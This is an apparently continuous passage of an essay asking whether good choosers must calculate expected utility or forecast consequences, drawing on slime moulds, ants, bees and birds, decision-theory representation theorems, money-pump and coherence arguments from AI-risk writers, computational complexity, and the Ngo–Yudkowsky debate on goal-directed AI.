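A cell that has found five food blocks on the right and two on the left would go right with a probability of 6/9, or 67%. The formula uses only past rewards. It fitted better than other rules, including the Gittins index, which takes account of expected future rewards and is the best possible strategy for the standard version of the problem.

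The cell doesn't have to add up its finds. If each patch of food draws more fluid towards it, the cell will roughly follow the rule. The layout of its body then represents the options, but nothing in this account represents what lies further along each row.

The rule ignores empty blocks, which is a weakness. Suppose a cell has found food in 6 of 20 blocks on the right and 4 of 5 on the left. The rule still favours the right, with a probability of 7/12, although food is much denser on the left. Still, in the simulations by Reid and colleagues, the rule did well compared with the best achievable performance.

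Another experiment looks more like forecasting. Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to three spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals. The cells slowed down when the fourth was due, although it never came. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) describes a possible mechanism, in which changes in pressure open channels in the cell's gel that take time to close. Whatever the mechanism, the cells anticipated the next cold, dry spell. But the experiment did not test whether they could predict the results of their own actions, which is what the forecasting claim is about.

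### Does the same mistake mean the same process?

Slime moulds also make a mistake that people make. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports an experiment in which Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered the cells a choice between a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture under bright light, which harms them. The cells chose the two about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a 1% mixture in the dark, few cells chose it, but about 80% now went to the 3% mixture and only about 20% to the 5% one.

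Beekman and Latty conclude that slime moulds compare options with each other instead of giving each an absolute value, and suggest that very different organisms share an underlying decision process. A shared process would support a loose version of the same-process claim.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) offers a more mechanical explanation. In its model, the more commitment an option has, the faster it gains more, much as a thick tube draws more fluid. If this feedback is weak, commitment stays spread out. With three options, the best might get only 36% and the others 32% each. With stronger feedback, the best option can get 96%, but an inferior one can also win if it gets a head start. The ideal feedback strength depends on the number of options, so adding a third option can change the balance between the first two.

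This explains why a poor third option can affect the choice, but not obviously why it should help the other dark option. Nicolis and colleagues suspect that feedback between groups of neurons also causes some human inconsistencies. If so, people and slime moulds may both choose through a race between growing commitments, a process very different from listing options and forecasting their results.

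Inconsistent choices aren't always bad. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal gathering food at the highest possible rate can break the usual rules of consistent choice, because the options available now can indicate what will be available soon. An observer who scores each choice separately would miss that the animal is maximising its rate of gathering food.

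### Ants and bees looking for a home

Colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* live in small crevices. When a colony loses its nest, scouts look for another. A scout that finds a good site leads nestmates there one at a time, and is more likely to do so if the site is better. The nestmates inspect the site and recruit others in turn. Once enough ants have gathered there, they switch to carrying the rest of the colony, which is faster than leading them.

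Most ants in this process know only one site. The number of ants at each site represents the colony's preference, and no ant has to compare the sites.

*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) reports that this process led colonies to choose more consistently than single ants did. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that 26 colonies split roughly equally between two nests, and that adding an inferior decoy changed the preferences of single ants but not those of the colonies.

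Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, used decision times to find out why. A chooser that compares two options should take longer to decide when it has both than when it has only one. If the options are instead in a race, the chooser should decide faster with both, because it takes whichever option finishes first.

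For example, suppose a colony takes either 100 or 200 minutes to move when only a good nest is available, and either 150 or 250 when only a poor one is, with equal chances in each case. If both are available and the two times are independent, the colony moves to whichever nest has the shorter time. It ends up in the good nest in three of the four equally likely pairs of times, without comparing the nests. Its average time over all four pairs is (100 + 100 + 150 + 200)/4 = 137.5 minutes, compared with 150 when only the good nest is available.

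The colonies indeed decided faster with two nests than with one, while single ants were slower. Sasaki and colleagues infer that a lone ant remembers the sites and compares them, which is closer to how we usually picture choice. Lone ants mostly picked the better of two nests, but did little better than chance with four good nests and four poor ones. Colonies did as well with eight nests as with two.

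Ants rarely have to choose a nest alone, so comparing single ants with colonies isn't quite fair. Even so, National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports that single ants do better than colonies when the difference between two nests is easy to see.

Honeybee swarms have a similar system, which the biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues have studied. Scouts search for tree holes while the rest of the swarm waits on a branch. A scout that finds a suitable hole comes back and performs a waggle dance, which indicates the hole's direction and distance. It repeats the dance more often for a better hole, then goes back for another look. It dances less after each trip until it stops.

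This fading exaggerates differences in quality. Suppose one scout starts with 90 repetitions for an excellent hole and another starts with 30 for a mediocre one, and each does 15 fewer after every trip. The first performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total and the second performs 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference at the start becomes a sevenfold difference in the totals.

Scouts also give a short buzz while butting dancers that advertise a rival site. This *stop signal* makes a dancer more likely to quit, which helps the swarm avoid deadlock between two equally good holes. When 20 or 30 scouts are at one hole at once, they have a *quorum*. They return and signal the other bees to warm up for flight, even if some scouts are still dancing for other holes.

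In one of Seeley's experiments, each swarm had a choice of five boxes, only one of which was an ideal size. Four of five swarms chose it. No bee had to visit every box or predict that a colony in a small hole would run out of honey in winter. Bees prefer roomy holes because natural selection favoured ancestors that did.

### The case for prediction

Some behavioural ecologists think accounts like these leave out the most important part of animal choice. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) argues that animal choice centres on a "prediction machine", a system for anticipating what each available action might lead to. Animals have to balance food, safety and reproduction as their surroundings change, and the paper argues, as Adlam and colleagues did, that a table of responses can't handle this. It accepts that simple rules, such as a fish's startle response to a predator, can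 work for situations that recur in much the same form.

Animals could still choose by compact rules. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* also says that choosing involves prediction "explicitly or implicitly". If any inherited preference that tends to turn out well counts as implicit prediction, then bees count as forecasting winters, and the claim no longer distinguishes a chooser with a world model from one without.

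Stevens, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, uses a chimpanzee fishing for termites to show how well a simple rule can work. As the chimpanzee catches termites, fewer remain at the mound. In some circumstances, the best policy is to leave when the catch rate drops below the average at other mounds. A chimpanzee that usually gets six termites a minute should therefore leave when it starts getting five. It needs to track its current rate and remember past ones, but it doesn't need to imagine the next mound. Experiments and field studies support the general predictions of the theory behind this rule, but often not its exact numbers.

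### Jays, apes and ravens

The best-known evidence that animals plan further ahead comes from crows and their relatives, and from apes. Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues kept western scrub-jays overnight in a set of rooms. The birds spent some mornings in a room with breakfast and others in a room without it. When they unexpectedly got nuts one evening, they stored more in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, each room had a different breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it lacked.

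The jays might have imagined being hungry in the morning. Or they might have learned to associate one room with hunger, and might tend to spread each kind of food around. Either explanation would fit much of what they did.

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call showed that bonobos and orangutans would take a suitable tool away and bring it back an hour later to get a reward. In ravens, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that the birds would pick out a stone that opened a box of food, even when the box was absent and would only return later.

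Critics reply that an animal may simply come to value a tool that it has used to get food. Johan Lind tested this idea by simulating a learner that picked up such values from experience. The simulated learner reproduced the main results for apes and ravens without any model of the future. That doesn't prove that the animals learned this way, but it does make taking the right tool weak evidence of planning. A devaluation test would provide better evidence. If a raven saw someone break the box, and then stopped choosing the stone before trying it again, a stored liking for the stone could not easily explain the change.

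### When conditions change

The evidence for forecasting is much stronger in Adams and Dickinson's rats than in slime moulds, ants or bees. These other organisms still choose well in the conditions they usually face, but the shortcomings of their methods become clear when those conditions change.

Reid and Beekman let slime moulds connect two food sources through a maze with more than 32,000 possible routes. The slime moulds often settled on a longer route than necessary. When Reid and Beekman then blocked some paths and opened others, many slime moulds withdrew and started again, and this time they always found a shortest route. Beekman and Latty think they succeeded because slime moulds avoid the slime they leave behind, which kept them away from their earlier routes.

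But the same habit is a handicap in a maze with long dead ends, because a slime mould that takes a wrong turn has to go back over its own slime, which it does slowly. Avoiding explored places works when they contain nothing more of use, but the cell cannot work out that this time the way back leads to the food.

Ant colonies in the same changing maze found the best route faster at first, but adapted less well when it changed. Reid attributes this to their stronger reliance on positive feedback, in which each ant's trail attracts more ants. (These were trail-laying ants. *Temnothorax* ants recruit one nestmate at a time, and their feedback is much weaker.)

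Choosers that don't forecast can often recover from a change, as long as its effects reach them and early mistakes do little harm. The termite-fishing chimpanzee will lower its average after visiting a few mounds that a rival has emptied. A rat that presses a lever out of habit will stop after a few spoiled pellets. If the first pellet were deadly, a rat would survive only if it could use what it had learned elsewhere or had inherited a dislike of the taste.

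## Does decision theory require a chooser to calculate expected utility?

Ants and slime moulds choose well in familiar conditions without working out what each option is worth, but they can choose badly in new ones. A chooser that did well in all conditions might have to calculate what each option is worth. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, contains several proofs that seem to support this idea.

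These proofs are *representation theorems*. They show that if a chooser's preferences obey certain rules, an observer can describe the chooser as maximising expected utility.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in the 1940s. It is about preferences among lotteries, which are options whose possible results have definite probabilities. A sure thing is a lottery with only one possible result. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) explains the theorem's four axioms roughly as follows.

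| Axiom | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | A chooser that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C |
| Continuity | If the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough |
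| Independence | A chooser that prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases |

Suppose a traveller who obeys these axioms prefers curry to soup, and soup to no dinner. Give curry a utility of 1 and no dinner a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that some gamble between curry and no dinner is exactly as good to the traveller as soup. If that gamble has a 70% chance of curry, soup gets a utility of 0.7.

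The traveller must now choose between two gambles. One is a coin toss between soup and no dinner, and the other is a 40% chance of curry, with no dinner otherwise. By independence, we can replace the soup with the equally good gamble, a 70% chance of curry. The coin toss is then as good as a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of curry, so the traveller must prefer the 40% chance. Comparing the expected utilities, 0.35 and 0.40, gives the same answer. This kind of substitution works for every lottery over the three dinners, and for longer menus. Conversely, if someone's preferences break any of the axioms, no set of utilities fits all of those preferences.

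In this proof, an observer works out the utilities from the traveller's preferences. The traveller may never have thought of the number 0.7, and we could just as well have given curry 100 and soup 70. So for a chooser that obeys the axioms, the theorem establishes the description claim, but it has no bearing on the forecasting claim or the same-process claim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a similar point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert paid $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one patient and turned down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more people by moving the money. If no reallocation would save more people, an observer can find a price per life that fits Robert's decisions, apart from options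 too big for the budget.

If Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between, his choices fit any price per life between those two figures. He may find it offensive to put a price on a life, and may simply have moved money around the budget until no change would save more lives.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that both probabilities and utilities can be derived from preferences among actions whose results depend on unknown facts, such as whether it will rain. The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is about whole policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible circumstance and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a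 policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances. The theorem comes closer to proving that good results require maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the chooser can rank all the results. It also doesn't specify how a chooser arrives at such a policy.

### Paying to go in circles

The usual argument that a capable chooser should obey the axioms is that breaking them can make it lose money for nothing. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each of which a chooser is willing to make, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all.

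A trader prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. The trader starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Each round leaves the trader with an apple again and three pennies poorer, so the loss after 100 rounds is $3. In Yudkowsky's version, which uses pizza toppings, the customer pays a penny for only one of the three swaps but still ends up with the original slice and less money.

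This is a strong argument against circular preferences, at least for a chooser that will meet such offers. A chooser that pays for every swap around a circle ends up with the option it started with and less money. The tenant whose $100 rule led to circular preferences among three flats could lose money to a landlord in the same way. But avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker requirement than obeying all four axioms, and most of the dispute is about completeness.

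### Options that a chooser cannot rank

A chooser can lack a preference between two options in two ways. One is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with $10 in each will prefer either one if we add a dollar to it. The other is what philosophers call a *preferential gap*. A doctor might have no preference between working in a city hospital and working on a ship, and still have none after the hospital offers another $1,000 a year. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so it requires more than that a chooser always ends up doing something.

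Let A be the hospital job at $80,000, A-minus the same job at $79,000, and B the job on the ship. The doctor prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. The doctor holds A, and a recruiter offers B in exchange. The doctor doesn't prefer A to B, so the doctor might accept. The recruiter then offers A-minus in exchange for B, and the doctor might accept for the same reason. The doctor would then have the original job at $1,000 a year less.

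The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that nothing forces the doctor to make both swaps. Unlike the fruit trader, the doctor can refuse either swap without acting against a preference. So the doctor can make it a rule never to take an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Having given up A for B, the doctor will then refuse A-minus and keep the job on the ship.

Thornley shows that this rule protects a chooser from every money pump of this kind, and never makes it act against its preferences, if the chooser has transitive preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can foresee its own later choices. Without foresight, the rule can fail. Suppose the doctor gives up A for B, the ship sinks, and the only choices left are A-minus and unemployment. Both are worse than A, so the rule forbids both. Thornley would blame this on the doctor's ignorance, because a doctor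 who had known the ship would sink would have kept A.

The rule also applies to a second example of Yudkowsky's. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples because her trades imply no consistent price for an orange. Yudkowsky infers that anyone who avoids such waste must trade as though they had consistent prices. But Alice could also have avoided the loss by following Thornley's rule. Before the last trade, she would have noticed that 5 apples and 1 orange is worse than what she started with, and kept her 2 apples and 2 oranges.

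Writers on AI risk often cite *coherence theorems*, which supposedly prove that any chooser that cannot be led into losing trades maximises expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about losing trades, and the complete class theorem assumes a complete ranking.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that this is partly a dispute about wording. Theorems do connect avoiding bad trades with expected utility if we assume the chooser has complete preferences, and a plain-English summary always leaves out some assumptions. Shah agreed that assuming complete preferences is doubtful, and said that earlier critics had already pointed this out.

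Thornley is right that the theorems fall short of what people have used them to prove, mainly because of the missing assumption. A chooser with gaps can be hard to exploit without having any fixed ranking of jobs or fruit. But an observer could easily miss the gaps. The doctor who gave up A for B and then refused A-minus made the same choices as someone who ranked B first, A second and A-minus third. We can see the gaps only by comparing this doctor with one who started on the ship and might accept A-minus. So the description claim can be a good guide to a chooser's behaviour even where it isn't strictly true. Bales, who wants to predict what AI systems will do rather than how they will decide, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

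### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

Even if money pump arguments supported every axiom, concluding that capable machines obey them all would take another step. Bales doubts both those arguments and that step.

Violating the continuity axiom doesn't expose a chooser to a money pump. Suppose a chooser will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some catastrophe, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. This violates the axiom and may seem extravagant, but each penny the chooser pays removes a risk it wants to avoid.

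Bales then points out that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose three directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. From best to worst, one ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody is in a position to exploit them or because voting has benefits that outweigh the risk.

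The same could hold for an AI system. Circular preferences cost it nothing unless someone finds them and has the right goods to trade. A swindler also has better methods, such as lying to the system or exploiting a better knowledge of the stock market. Developers could therefore gain more by teaching a system about finance than by removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

Bales also considers a system that builds its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C. An inconsistent system may therefore have reason not to make its successor consistent.

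These considerations don't show that consistency is useless. Bales concludes that development will probably push AI systems towards it, especially in situations that they often meet and where the losses would be serious. Grace (2021) also defends such a pressure in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* does too, holding that advanced systems will tend towards consistency but need not reach it.

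Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But if a machine is much more capable than we are, its remaining lapses may be too subtle for us to notice, and we may do best to treat it as consistent. This is plausible for lapses that only a superior mind could find, but less convincing for obvious but harmless ones like the board's.

### A utility function for everything

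Shah makes a more basic objection, similar to how McGregor and colleagues described a broken thermostat as a maximiser. We can score every action 1 if it is what the chooser would do at that point, and 0 if it isn't. Even a robot that only twitches then gets the highest possible total.

The method works even for the trader who paid three pennies for nothing. As Bales describes, we can say that the trader values a banana more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. These preferences aren't circular, because "an apple at the start" and "an apple after the third trade" now count as different things. On this description, the trader paid three pennies in total and got exactly what they wanted.

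The axioms do not determine what counts as a result. If results are amounts of fruit and money, the axioms rule out the trader's behaviour. If a result is a complete history of what happened, including every action, they rule out hardly any observed behaviour. The description claim therefore has content only if we restrict what counts as a result. Bales adds that we must also restrict which beliefs we attribute to the machine. Otherwise we could explain almost any action by crediting the machine with strange enough expectations.

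Yudkowsky has replied that this objection misunderstands how the argument works. Developers mostly train AI systems in environments where the systems are graded on later results, and a system that goes in circles scores worse. Natural selection similarly works against animals that go in circles, which is why most everyday animal behaviour looks like the pursuit of ranked desires. Nobody expects training to produce a system that prefers one particular sequence of pointless trades.

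That is a reasonable prediction, but it rests on facts about training, not on a theorem about rationality. Shah had allowed for such arguments, and thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals.

How far such pressure goes depends on what the surroundings reward. Critics of Yudkowsky's reply imagine a classroom where pupils trade pretend shares but care only about making the price show a funny number. These pupils would keep passing up easy profits. Defenders answer that they would soon run out of money, and that anyone who did care about profit would then set the prices. Both descriptions seem right, but the second assumes that players without money can't trade. If everyone got a fresh allowance each morning, the pupils could keep passing up profits forever.

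### From good choices to good procedures

All of this concerns what a chooser prefers and picks. The economist Herbert Simon argued that his field had paid too little attention to how people reach their choices. He distinguished *substantive rationality*, which a choice has if it serves the chooser's goals in the circumstances, from *procedural rationality*, which a chooser has if it reaches its choices by a sensible process, given what it can know and compute.

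Chess illustrates the difference between defining the best choice and finding it. The rules determine whether each possible move leads to a win, a draw or a loss when both sides play perfectly. "Play a move that leads to the best of these results" is correct advice, but it doesn't help a player with three minutes on the clock, who needs advice about what to look at and when to stop looking.

Suppose a chooser has to pick one of 10 options at each of 10 steps. There are 100 ways to take the first two steps and 10 billion ways to take all ten. A chooser that considered one path every second would need 317 years to consider them all. A computer that considered a billion paths a second would need 10 seconds. If the plan had 20 steps, the same computer would need more than 3,000 years. If chance can make each action turn out in three ways, even the 10-step plan has about 590 trillion possible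 paths, and the computer needs almost a week.

Counting paths can exaggerate the difficulty, however, because there may be a faster method than checking every path. If the ten steps don't affect each other, the chooser can pick the best option at each one separately, which takes only 100 evaluations. If many paths lead to the same situations, so that only 1,000 situations can arise at each step, the chooser can start from the last step, record the best option in each situation, and work backwards. That takes 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 evaluations instead of 10 billion.

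### Problems that stay hard

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory problems require, whatever method a computer uses. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces it with the example of a salad bar. A customer can make a salad quickly by looking at each ingredient once and taking every one that tastes good by itself, but some of these may taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients have 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and considering one per second would take 34 years. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days, and 60 would take about 37 years.

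If the tastes of the salads follow no pattern, nobody can avoid this search, because any untried salad might be the best. Usually there is a pattern. We might be able to calculate any salad's taste from a score for each ingredient and a penalty for each pair that clashes. But even then, finding the best salad is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for finding it could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

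Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the question was still publicly unsettled in late November 2026. It also notes that a proof of P = NP would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have each released an AI-generated proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson now gives P ≠ NP a 96% chance of being true. But the two companies' AI systems had earlier refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard NP-hard problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. Such problems may therefore be easier than researchers had assumed, but still hard. If the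 time grew like 2 to the power of the square root of the size, for example, a problem of size 60 would be trivial, but one of size 3,600 would need as many steps as the salad bar with 60 ingredients.

Hardness of this kind doesn't depend on what the chooser is made of. Stenseke explains that for any two reasonable types of computer, including neural networks, the time one needs for a problem should be at most a fixed power of the time the other needs. A brain or a new chip might be a million times faster, but the time it needs would still grow explosively with the size of the problem.

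Calculating expected utility in full detail is intractable for many realistic problems. Bales reports an argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that a chooser can't avoid this difficulty by getting the same answers another way. They argue that a chooser that always acts as though it maximised expected utility has still solved the problem, which is just as hard for a heuristic or a trained network as for an explicit calculation. If they are right, no chooser acts exactly as though it maximised expected utility across all complex problems.

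Bales thinks the description can still hold approximately. A chooser can group situations so that it has fewer to tell apart, or act consistently only in the situations it is likely to meet. Hardness results also concern the worst cases, and many real salad bars have few clashes. But choosers that have to approximate can do so in different ways, and the axioms don't determine which is best.

### The best program for the machine

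If a chooser calculates how much calculation each decision deserves, that calculation also takes time, and so would a further calculation about whether to make it. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress by judging the chooser's program from outside. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program for the same machine would do better, on average, in the environment the machine will face. The program doesn't need to calculate that it is the best, since a designer, natural selection or a training process may have found it.

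*Resource-rational analysis* applies the same idea to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, whose work on strategy choice Sripada discusses, ask which way of thinking would give a person the best results after subtracting the time and effort it takes. They then compare the answer with what people do, and revise their assumptions about the mind's limits if the two don't match.

To see how much the answer depends on the chooser, suppose someone has to pick one of two options, and the right choice is worth $10 more than the wrong one. The chooser can imagine how things would turn out, but each attempt is right about which option is better only 70% of the time. The chooser decides in advance how many attempts to make, then picks the option that the majority of them favor.

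| Times imagined | Chance of choosing right | Net value at 50 cents each | Net value at 1 cent each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | $6.50 | $6.99 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $6.34 | $7.81 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $5.87 | $8.32 |
| 15 | 95.0% | $2.00 | $9.35 |
| 31 | 99.0% | −$5.60 | $9.59 |

If each attempt to imagine the outcome takes time worth 50 cents, the best policy is to imagine it once and act on the result. If each attempt takes time worth one cent, the best number is 31. The best number also depends on the stakes. If a right choice is worth $100 more than a wrong one, the chooser whose attempts each take 50 cents' worth of time should imagine the outcome 15 times. A chooser that imagines the outcome once and another that imagines it 31 times can therefore each be using the best procedure available to it, though an observer might think that only the second was rational.

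Resource-rational analysis can become as empty as Shah's utility function. If a theorist can freely assume how demanding thinking is and how limited people's resources are, almost any blunder can count as the best use of those resources, and the analysis only redescribes what people do. The claim that people choose in a resource-rational way therefore needs separate evidence about these demands and limits, such as how long each step takes or how much a person can hold in memory.

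The example does support the inference that the best shortcuts for people need not be the best for other choosers. In chess, for example, programmers have worked out the result of perfect play from essentially every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in tables. A computer with these tables can play such endings perfectly by looking up the answers, without looking ahead. A person could memorise only a tiny fraction of them, and does better with rules of thumb such as bringing the king to the centre.

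But a machine that need not evaluate options as humans do may still do so. In the tree with 10 options at each step, even a machine a million times faster than a person can look only six steps further in the same time. In a deep enough problem, it will still have to ignore most of the branches, judge positions without following them to the end, or reuse earlier work. People do all of these things, so a fast machine may resemble them in its general approach, even if it ignores different branches.

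Some shortcuts can help a chooser however much computing power it has. According to Todd, take-the-best can beat a method that weighs every cue because it has less opportunity to fit chance patterns in a small data set. A machine with unlimited computing power but records of only 50 towns would have the same reason to ignore most of the cues, though with records of a million towns it could safely weigh them all.

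## Must a powerful chooser forecast consequences?

The argument that a powerful chooser must forecast consequences rests on how hard some problems are. A chooser that keeps reaching its goals in a complicated, changing world seems to need some way of telling which actions lead to them. The theorems of decision theory can't show that it has to forecast anything, because they concern what a chooser prefers.

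### Choosing by predicted results

Yudkowsky's version of this argument starts from consequentialist cognition, which Arbital defines as choosing actions by their predicted results. For example, people go to the airport because they expect to be in another city afterwards.

Choosing this way doesn't require forecasting the results of every possible action. In *backward chaining*, a chooser starts from the result it wants, asks what would bring that about, and repeats the question until it reaches something it can do now. A traveller who wants to be in Oxford tonight needs a flight, which requires a ticket, which the traveller can buy now.

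A chess program forecasts only what will happen on the board, but people can also forecast across domains. A player can foresee that a good move will help win a game and then a tournament, and that the prize money will pay for a rental car to fetch milk. Arbital treats this ability as a critical part of human intelligence. The claim that a powerful chooser must forecast consequences is therefore much more demanding if it requires forecasting across domains than if one domain is enough.

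Arbital contrasts forecasters with systems that only behave as if they forecast, such as natural selection and the Pong program. A rat that has learned a maze may also be only repeating the turns that led to food last time. As with the lever-pressing rats, we could tell whether it forecasts only by changing something, for example by letting the rat see someone move the food before its next run.

### From optimisation to forecasting

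Natural selection has achieved a great deal without forecasting, but Yudkowsky argues that it favoured reproduction so strongly, for so long, that it eventually produced humans, who do forecast. Training might likewise produce machines that forecast. If a training process searches a wide enough range of designs for those that get the best results, some of the most effective may forecast.

Forecasting might win such a contest because it can require much less storage. Suppose a city has 10 roads, each of which can be clear, slow or closed, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A courier that stores the best route for each combination needs 59,049 entries for a single destination. A courier that adds up travel times needs only 20 numbers, a clear time and a slow time for each road, and can use them for every destination in the city.

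According to Arbital, developers probably can't easily keep forecasting out of useful systems. Some people have proposed *oracles*, which answer questions instead of acting. But people would want to ask an oracle for plans, and making a good plan requires considering what its steps would lead to. Others have proposed systems that imitate people, but an AI that perfectly imitated a person who plans would have to represent planning internally.

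These are good reasons to expect that strong optimisation will often produce forecasters, but they don't show that it must. Natural selection produced humans, but it also produced slime moulds and honeybees, which choose well without any clear sign of forecasting the results of their actions. An imitator might reproduce only the choices people commonly make, which it could do without planning. Arbital itself suggests only that forecasting "may to some extent be" a default outcome of optimising hard enough.

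### Would aliens plan?

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that people and aliens could talk to each other because they would think in similar ways. All problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, and Minsky thought these limits would push them towards the same methods.

If a scene has 50 features, a mind could attend to any of about a quadrillion sets of them. A mind that took in each scene as a whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. To learn, a mind has to divide the world into objects that behave predictably, and then learn which actions change them. According to Minsky, the most powerful discoveries of this kind let an animal plan by predicting where a chain of imagined actions would lead.

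Minsky's other argument is that simple ideas have few close alternatives. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted. So any mind that searches through simple processes should find ordinary arithmetic long before a strange substitute. Minsky suspected the same was true of ideas about objects, causes and goals.

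Minsky called these arguments "very weak", and the experiment supports only the part about arithmetic. He also admitted he could not prove that every intelligent problem-solver must break hard problems into easier ones, but he knew of no other idea as powerful. There is now at least one candidate, because engineers can train a network to choose well without giving it any sub-goals.

The argument from scarcity can also count against forecasting, because forecasting takes time and a chooser may have little of it. A machine with far more memory and speed than a person has different shortages, so its best methods may differ from a person's.

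Minsky's argument is stronger for a chooser that has to solve new problems quickly. Coral animals build structures larger than the pyramids, but Minsky didn't count this as intelligence, because they can't solve a wide range of new problems. Evolution took something like a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. A slow process can try things and keep what works, but a chooser with little time can't make a trillion attempts.

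### Understanding the world without acting on it

In an online conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that intelligence and goal-seeking are so closely connected. He suggested that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. They might understand the world much better than people do but be much less inclined to act on it. For example, an AI trained to prove theorems might become far better than any human mathematician without having goals in the outside world.

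Yudkowsky replied that it is hard to build a system that drives red cars very well but couldn't easily learn to drive blue ones. Many problems have the same form, in which a solver looks for something that will produce a high-scoring result. He argued that someone who knew which abilities people reuse when they prove theorems would find it more plausible that the same abilities extend to making tools and manipulating people. But he granted that a shallower system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of patterns and searching very widely.

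Ngo answered that human history may be a poor guide to machines. Our ancestors spent their days surviving rather than solving mathematics problems, and evolution did very little to adapt human brains to science. It should therefore be easier to build a machine as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at the things people evolved to do. Ngo later added in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI systems had mastered chess and other famous challenges with far less general ability than people had expected them to need.

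Some of the AI systems that have since proved famous conjectures also write software and carry out long tasks, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's picture of red and blue cars. But developers trained these systems for both kinds of work, so their range doesn't show that gaining one ability also gives a system the other.

Ngo's theorem-prover also isn't a clear counterexample to the forecasting claim. If it chooses steps by working out where they would lead, it forecasts within mathematics as a chess program does within chess. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how far a capable system's forecasts and goals would extend beyond its own subject.

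In their next conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed someone whose sense of honour leads them to turn down money. Ngo pointed out that people often don't see concepts like honour as means to an end, even though evolution shaped those concepts. Yudkowsky replied that this is because people don't fully know their own minds, and that their thinking can still be consequentialist. A mind can be "navigating paths through time", in Yudkowsky's phrase, without putting any forecasts into words.

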